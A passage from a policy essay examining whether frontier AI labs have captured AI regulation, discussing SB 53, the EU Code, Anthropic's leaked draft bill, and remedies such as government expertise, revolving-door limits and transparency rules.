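The usual defence of labs' influence is that regulators need advice from people who understand the technology, most of whom work at the labs or used to. Wei and colleagues accept this and call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. This is a good reason to consult labs, but not to consult only them or let them write the text. The former staffer remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government experts on cybercrime. They gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that served the company.

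Governments may also find it harder to resist the labs' influence later. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group, in which firms gain stature as their industry grows. An agency that waits until the industry has matured to build its own expertise may find that the companies are already strong enough to stop it.

Defenders also point out that labs disagree with one another. Anthropic gave SB 1047 lukewarm support while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Meta refused to sign the EU Code. They argue that an industry this divided can't dictate policy as a bloc, and that officials can use one lab's evidence to check another's. But a single company can capture a rule, and rivals can share an interest even when they fight over details. For example, no large lab is likely to object to setting its own thresholds. Trade associations can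 also hide disagreements. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study called apparent industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments tend to defer to it.

A company that wants no regulation can accuse its opponents of trying to capture the regulator, a lobbying tactic that some writers call *reverse regulatory capture*. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that make such accusations when it suits them. Their examples include evidence to the House of Lords from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that promised in 2023 to fund politicians who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". They also cite research showing that talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry.

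Some of the critics also reach conclusions that would suit companies. The R Street Institute wants private bodies such as insurers to govern AI in place of new laws, and mentions credit-rating agencies as a model. Yew and Judge use the same agencies as a warning, because banks paid for their own ratings and so gave the agencies a strong reason to rate them generously. Dickinson argues that existing law on harm, fraud and contracts can deal with AI, and that new statutes would serve Google and Facebook. Existing law may be enough for many ordinary harms, but courts usually award damages after someone has been hurt, which is little help if the harm is a pandemic.

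The accusation may still be true, because a company that profits from weak rules can be right that a rival wants to write strong ones for its own benefit. Officials should be as suspicious of companies that oppose a rule as of those that request it, and should give more weight to people who held their views before they had money at stake.

### Three cases

OpenAI's staff helped turn "frontier" from an adjective into a regulatory category, so the industry's influence is clear. It is less clear that the public has lost anything. The category spares small developers, so it doesn't fit the complaint that labs want rules that burden smaller rivals. The more likely harm is that a law about the largest models takes up attention that legislators might have given to smaller systems that are biased or unreliable.

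Passing a law on frontier AI models doesn't prevent a legislature from regulating other AI. The EU, for example, regulates high-risk uses of AI in the same act that covers the most powerful models. It would be reasonable to call the labs' influence regulatory capture if legislators had shelved other AI bills because they thought a frontier law was enough, and if companies had encouraged that belief. Researchers could check this by tracking such bills in states with and without frontier laws, and by reading what sponsors, governors and lobbyists said when the bills failed. Without that evidence, the labs' influence has not been shown to cause harm.

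**Self-written frameworks** are the most serious of the three cases, because the laws are in force or soon will be and the labs' influence is on record. A legislature that starts from company policies is working from requirements that companies have already found tolerable. The outcome is still hard to judge. Compulsory frameworks are probably better for the public than no law, since companies must now publish them and can be fined for ignoring them, but they are weak compared with SB 1047.

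The changes that opponents won during the passage of SB 53, especially the loss of independent audits and the cut in the maximum penalty, may be better candidates for regulatory capture than the framework itself. Legislators made the changes to satisfy opponents, mostly from business, so the changes largely meet the second part of the test. Whether they harmed the public depends on what audits would have found.

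Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and cover many of the same companies as California's system, so they will provide some evidence of whether California's legislators gave up something valuable under pressure from industry. Finding serious breaches that California's system had missed would show that they did, while several years of competent, demanding audits that found nothing important would show that they gave up little. It would also help to know whether companies make their thresholds vaguer now that a state can fine them for breaking a clear promise.

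The leaked text of Anthropic's draft bill is the clearest evidence of a lab trying to write law, and it was easier on developers than the framework Anthropic had published. Wei and colleagues had already reported that many companies support regulation more strongly in public than in private. But Congress has not passed the bill, so there is no outcome to judge. One of the bill's main features was overriding stronger state laws, which none of the leading proposals in early December would do.

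Anthropic's draft would become a case of capture if Congress adopted its most lenient terms because Anthropic had proposed them, and those terms then kept a dangerous model in use. Investigators would need congressional offices' drafts from before and after Anthropic sent its text, along with the messages between the offices and the company. Matching wording would not be enough, because another drafter could have copied the harm threshold from California law, where it originated. Evidence that an office dropped its own stricter standard after reading Anthropic's draft would be much stronger.

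### Whether the remedies would work

Wei and colleagues prioritize building expertise in government and civil society. They suggest public computing infrastructure, proper funding for the US standards agency NIST, and research money that doesn't come from industry. This is sound advice, and Britain's institute shows that a government can build a strong team in a few years. But expertise would remove only part of governments' dependence on labs, because even an expert tester needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. Governments would also need a legal right of access.

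Fixing one kind of capture can also cause another. The quickest way for a government to gain expertise is to hire from the labs, and those hires may bring the labs' outlook with them. Wei and colleagues recommend stricter limits on the jobs officials take after leaving government, but warn that government still needs to attract skilled people. A long ban on returning to industry would deter many of the best candidates, while a short ban on lobbying former colleagues, combined with better pay, would probably deter fewer.

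Many of the experts thought targeted measures could do little about cultural capture. Hiring from more varied backgrounds and warning officials about the problem should help somewhat. An agency could also ask someone from outside the field to argue against each major decision, though that person would need enough technical knowledge to be taken seriously.

Birhane and colleagues draw on a proposal from the fight against the tobacco industry, which was to separate public and private interests and set binding rules for all contact between them. Binding rules would suit AI well, but full separation would not. Health officials could study smokers without the tobacco companies' help, whereas governments need the labs' help to study the most advanced models, which exist only on the labs' computers.

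Several other remedies would give people outside industry an earlier say. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a proposal exists may be the most important, because it determines what the law will look like. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024) lists the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent sources of information as things the public needs to challenge decisions. The drafting of the EU Code shows that an invitation to comment isn't enough, since model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

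More participation also takes time, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Wagner's work suggests that if an agency simply invites more comments, large companies can send more too, and their opponents will struggle to keep up. Governments could limit the length of submissions, or pay public advocates to read and answer the technical ones.

Transparency rules are the easiest remedy, but most of the experts doubted that they would be enough. One thought that making legislators disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. In the case of Anthropic's draft, a register of meetings would have recorded the unsurprising fact that the company had been in touch with a few congressional offices about AI safety, but not the 37 pages of text. If offices had to publish any bill language that a company gave them, voters could have compared the draft with Anthropic's public framework without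 waiting for a leak. Wei and colleagues warn that measures against lobbying can face legal barriers in the United States, but an office could choose to publish such drafts without a new law.
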